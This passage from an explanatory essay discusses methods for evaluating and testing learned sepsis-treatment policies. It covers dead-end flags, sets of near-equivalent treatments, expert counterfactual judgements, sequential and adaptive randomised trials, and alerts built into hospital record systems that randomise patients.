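The flags are better understood as warnings of high risk than as confirmed dead ends. In theory, a dead end has a value of −1, but the method raises its most serious flag when the median value across the 25 treatments falls below −0.25, which corresponds to an estimated 25% risk of death. Records also cannot prove that a state is a dead end, because they do not show what an untried treatment would have done.

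Confounding by indication also remains a problem. If doctors give the highest vasopressor doses mainly to dying patients, those doses will look lethal. Fatemi and colleagues argue that survivors and non-survivors were not inherently different, because their SOFA scores and estimated values were similar before the first flag. But patients with the same scores can still look very different to a doctor. The study used ordinary double Q-learning and included no test at another hospital. A follow-up on MIMIC-IV, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds a conservative penalty and gives more weight to the worst estimated outcomes. These changes help with treatments that are rare in the data, but they don't correct for differences in severity that the records miss.

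If doctors gave up on a patient because of a wrong flag, they could cause the death it predicted. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method on its own to deny a patient treatment.

### A choice of near-equivalent treatments

Another approach leaves the final choice to the doctor. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) learn a policy that recommends a set of treatments with nearly the same estimated value. The doctor can then consider side effects, the patient's wishes or anything else missing from the reward.

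Small concessions can add up over a long stay. Suppose the best policy gives 80% survival, and the doctor may choose any treatment that keeps at least 95% of the best value available at that point. One such choice lowers survival to 76% at worst. If the doctor loses 5% at each of 18 steps, survival falls to 0.80 × 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or 32%. Tang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the doctor will always pick the worst treatment in each later set. With $\zeta$ as the permitted loss, the set is

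$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)\},$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of the best policy and $Q^{\pi}$ includes those worst later choices. A treatment stays in the set only if the whole course remains within 5% of the best. The proof that such sets exist covers problems in which a patient never returns to an earlier state, which is not true of clustered sepsis states.

Tang and colleagues used the AI Clinician's 750-state design on 20,940 MIMIC-III patients. With a 5% margin, half the states had more than one recommended treatment, and states with a better outlook had more options. Many of the sets plausibly grouped similar fluid doses, but the method also treated very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The team suggests that some patients were so ill that either option led to the same result. The same pattern could arise if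 a state mixed patients who needed very different care.

| Policy | Doubly robust value | Weighted doubly robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Single best treatment | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Set with a 5% margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The doctors' observed average was 73.1, with survival scored as 100 and death as −100. Without discounting, a value of 91.6 would mean about two-thirds fewer deaths than under the doctors. Tang and colleagues report an effective sample size of 2,801 out of 4,189, but this counts the patients with usable records, and a few of them could still account for most of the weight. They acknowledge the limits of off-policy evaluation and present the study mainly as a way to find reasonable alternatives.

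The value of a set of treatments also depends on which one the doctor chooses. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a model of the clinician's choice when calculating that value. Its sets are meant for treatments whose outcomes can't be distinguished using the data. A fixed 5% margin is a different criterion, and could exclude a good treatment because two of its ten patients happened to die.

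### Asking experts about untaken treatments

Doctors could also fill some gaps in the data by judging what would have happened on a different treatment. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, show why adding these judgements as extra patients can bias the results. Suppose one patient would survive on either of two drugs and another would die on either, so every policy has a survival rate of 50%. If an expert assesses the other drug only for the first patient, and the analyst adds the answer as a third patient, the survival rate appears to be about 67%.

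Their solution divides each patient's weight between the real outcome and the expert's judgements, so that every patient still counts once. For a single decision with equal weights, the estimate for one patient is

$$\pi(a \mid s)\,r + \sum_{b \ne a} \pi(b \mid s)\,g_b,$$

where $r$ is the real outcome of treatment $a$ and $g_b$ is the expert's prediction for treatment $b$. If a patient survived on fluid, an expert predicts a 60% chance of survival on norepinephrine, and the policy would give norepinephrine 70% of the time, the estimate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%.

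With repeated decisions, the expert has to predict the patient's whole future under the policy being evaluated. Doctors would find it easier to predict what would happen if usual care followed, so Tang and Wiens also tested that kind of judgement, with and without a correction from a learned patient model. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 sepsis patients each:

| Method | Typical error | Effective sample size | Rank correlation with true values |
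|---|---|---|---|
| No expert judgements | 0.113 | 77 | 0.60 |
| Judgements added as extra patients | 0.128 | 207 | 0.09 |
| Reweighted, perfect judgements | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 |
| Reweighted, judgements assume usual care | 0.070 | 994 | 0.96 |
| The same, with correction | 0.028 | 994 | 0.98 |

The improvement is large, but the judgements came from the simulator, where the right answers are known. The effective sample size of 994 was also calculated by counting predictions as observed outcomes. With real doctors, the estimates would partly reflect what they already believe, so a policy that improved on those beliefs might score badly. Doctors would also have to make 312,000 predictions to judge all 24 untaken treatments at 13 steps for 1,000 patients, so Tang and Wiens suggest using a model to fill in most of them.

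Mandyam and Tang (2024) found in *CANDOR* that, for single decisions, poor judgements can make an estimate worse than using no judgements. They propose doubly robust versions of the method, one of which held up best when both the judgements and the outcome model were wrong. In *APRIL*, Mandyam (2025) replaces the doctors with language models that predict clinical measurements. This usually improved the estimates, but only up to a point. The treating doctor might know how the patient looked, which a language model can't learn from the record, so asking for judgements at the bedside could have an advantage over asking for them later.

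### Randomising only between accepted doses

A small amount of randomisation can provide what these methods lack. In the earlier example, 1,000 patients look identical in the record, but half are mildly ill and half are severely ill. A high dose lowers mortality from 10% to 5% in the mildly ill and from 50% to 45% in the severely ill. Suppose doctors insist on the low dose for 300 mildly ill patients and on the high dose for 300 severely ill ones. They accept either dose for the other 400, half of whom are severely ill, and the hospital's software assigns those patients a dose at random.

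| Patients | High dose: deaths | Low dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor chose | 135 of 300 (45%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Software chose | 50 of 200 (25%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Everyone | 185 of 500 (37%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The bottom row is the earlier misleading record, in which the high dose appears to double mortality. The middle row gives the correct benefit of five points, although nobody measured severity and no patient received a dose the doctor had rejected. This estimate only requires a record of which patients the software randomised.

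The result applies to patients for whom doctors accept either dose, and may not hold for the other 600. It is also imprecise, because with 200 patients in each group the 95% interval runs from about 14 points of benefit to 4 points of harm. The trial would need to randomise about 1,250 patients to each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If doctors choose all the later doses, the trial measures the effect of one dose followed by usual care.

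### Randomising more than once

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, also tests later decisions. It randomises patients to a first treatment and then, depending on how they respond, randomises them again. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* distinguishes this from assigning fixed sequences of treatments. *Recent innovations in adaptive trial designs* explains that the second randomisation keeps the later comparison causal.

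In the example that introduced the Bellman equation, 40% of patients given norepinephrine still had low blood pressure four hours later. Suppose a trial gives norepinephrine to 500 patients and then randomises the 200 whose pressure stays low to usual care or early vasopressin. The 300 patients who became stable count towards both strategies. If 55 of 100 survive on usual care and 70 of 100 on vasopressin, overall survival after starting with norepinephrine is 76% with usual care and 82% with vasopressin when needed. If survival is 78% for patients who start with fluid instead, fluid would have looked better than norepinephrine in a trial that randomised only the first treatment, and the strategy with 82% survival would have been missed.

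Such a trial might have two or three decision points, not 18, because each new randomisation divides the remaining patients into smaller groups. *An Overview of Adaptive Designs and Some of Their Challenges* warns that the design is unlikely to suit diseases or treatments that take a long time to assess. But in septic shock, blood pressure responds quickly enough to guide the next randomisation, even if the trial takes months to count deaths.

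The trial can also change patients' chances of receiving each treatment as results come in. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* (Norwood, Davidian and Laber, 2024) applies Thompson sampling, in which the chance of receiving a treatment follows the current probability that it is the best one. If the data so far give vasopressin an 80% chance of being better, about 80% of the next patients receive it. This is a restricted form of online reinforcement learning, in which doctors choose the options in advance and statisticians record every probability. The analysis has to use those probabilities, because otherwise a change in the kind of patients who arrive could look like a treatment effect. Learning is also slow if the outcome is death within 90 days, since many patients will enter before the first results are available.

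An adaptive platform trial uses one continuing protocol while investigators add new treatments and drop unsuccessful ones. REMAP-CAP, an international intensive care trial, tests treatments for severe pneumonia this way and can randomise the same patient to several kinds of treatment. A platform trial could also test a learned policy's advice, but investigators would have to specify which version of the policy they were testing.

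### Randomisation inside the record system

Hospital software can make such trials cheaper by finding eligible patients and randomising them during ordinary care. The Cleveland Clinic's vasopressin pilot (NCT06709573) includes adults with septic shock who are receiving more than 5 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute and no similar drug. An alert prompts the doctor to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is 10 to 20 micrograms per minute in the early group and 20 to 35 in the standard group. According to FindATrial, the main aim is to see whether the alerts lead the two groups to start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. That is a sensible first step, because a larger trial would reveal little about timing if doctors ignored the alerts.

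*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (Chen, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automated trial of oral fluid restriction in patients with acute heart failure. Its design paper, *Rationale and design of the THIRST Alert feasibility study*, explains that the record system at one London hospital selects patients, alerts their doctors, randomises the patients and collects the outcomes. Because the risk was low, patients could opt out verbally instead of signing a consent form. A trial of vasopressor doses would need closer ethical review, even if both doses were in common use.

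The same software can test a model's advice. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that randomises patients in a study of whether a risk model speeds up diagnosis of autoimmune disease. Such systems have been difficult to move to other hospitals because each hospital has its own software set-up. To address this, *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomisation tool designed to work across hospitals.

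*Phenobarbital as an Adjuvant to benzodiazepines when compared to Single-agent benzodiazepine Treatment*, the protocol for a trial in alcohol withdrawal, reports that intensive care has few examples so far. Its investigators worry that doctors may be less willing to follow the software when it recommends an unfamiliar sedative. A learned policy that recommends unusual doses would face the same resistance.

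### Combining trials and records

A trial of fixed treatments can miss the value of doctors' unrecorded knowledge, which may improve their decisions in ordinary care. Suppose a high dose lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in severely ill patients but raises it from 10% to 15% in mildly ill ones, and the two groups are equally large and look the same in the record.

| Strategy | Mortality |
|---|---|
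| Low dose for everyone | 30% |
| High dose for everyone | 27.5% |
| Doctors choose, giving the high dose to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill | 26.5% |

A trial of the two doses would favour giving everyone the high dose, which is worse than letting doctors decide. Adding a group that receives usual care would reveal this. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) analyses this kind of design, a sequential trial with one additional observational arm. The trial and observational data must represent the same population and record the same measurements and rewards. Ordinary hospital records often don't meet these requirements, because trials exclude some patients and measure outcomes more carefully.

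A trial can also measure the error in an observational estimate. In the first dosing example, the high dose looked 19 points worse in the full record but was five points better among the randomised patients, an error of 24 points. An analyst could adjust a similar estimate at another hospital by 24 points, but this would be correct only if doctors there chose doses in the same way. Liao and colleagues note that differences between sites, hidden confounding and thin coverage commonly occur together. Randomising one choice removes the confounding for that choice, but not the site differences or the thin coverage.

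### Whether records can do more than suggest trials

Some researchers think records should at most suggest hypotheses for trials. Fatemi and colleagues argue that finding the best policy requires exhaustive trial and error, which hospitals cannot allow, and they consider supposedly optimal policies learned from records largely unreliable in medicine. Sensitivity bounds do not make these policies reliable, because the analyst still has to guess how strong the hidden confounding is.

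The opposing argument is that trials can never cover every decision doctors have to make, because there are too many possible sequences of treatment. SCCM describes critical care as a matter of individual decisions, even where guidelines provide general algorithms. Doctors will base those decisions on some kind of evidence, and a careful analysis of thousands of patients may be better than memory and habit. Tang and Wiens add that trying a new policy on patients can itself be dangerous, so researchers need a way to screen policies beforehand.

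A trial can test a policy as a whole by randomising patients to its advice or to usual care. It doesn't have to include every possible sequence of treatments, so the number of sequences is a weaker objection to trials than it appears. Such a trial would not show which pieces of advice helped, and its result might no longer apply after a software update. But it would show whether patients do better with the policy than with usual care, which a hospital needs to know before using it. The case for relying on records is stronger where no trial is feasible and the data include most of the doctors' reasons for their treatment choices. Insulin dosing comes closer to meeting these conditions than septic shock does.

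As with the diuretic policy, records can also make a trial much smaller by showing where a policy and doctors disagree. Suppose they disagree about 20% of patients, and following the policy would lower mortality in that group from 30% to 25%. If mortality is also 30% in the other patients, a trial of all patients would need about 33,000 in each group to detect the overall difference of one percentage point. A trial that randomised only the patients they disagree about, and only when the doctor accepts either treatment, would need about 1,250 in each group. If doctors always accepted both treatments, hospitals would have to screen about 12,500 patients to find those 2,500.
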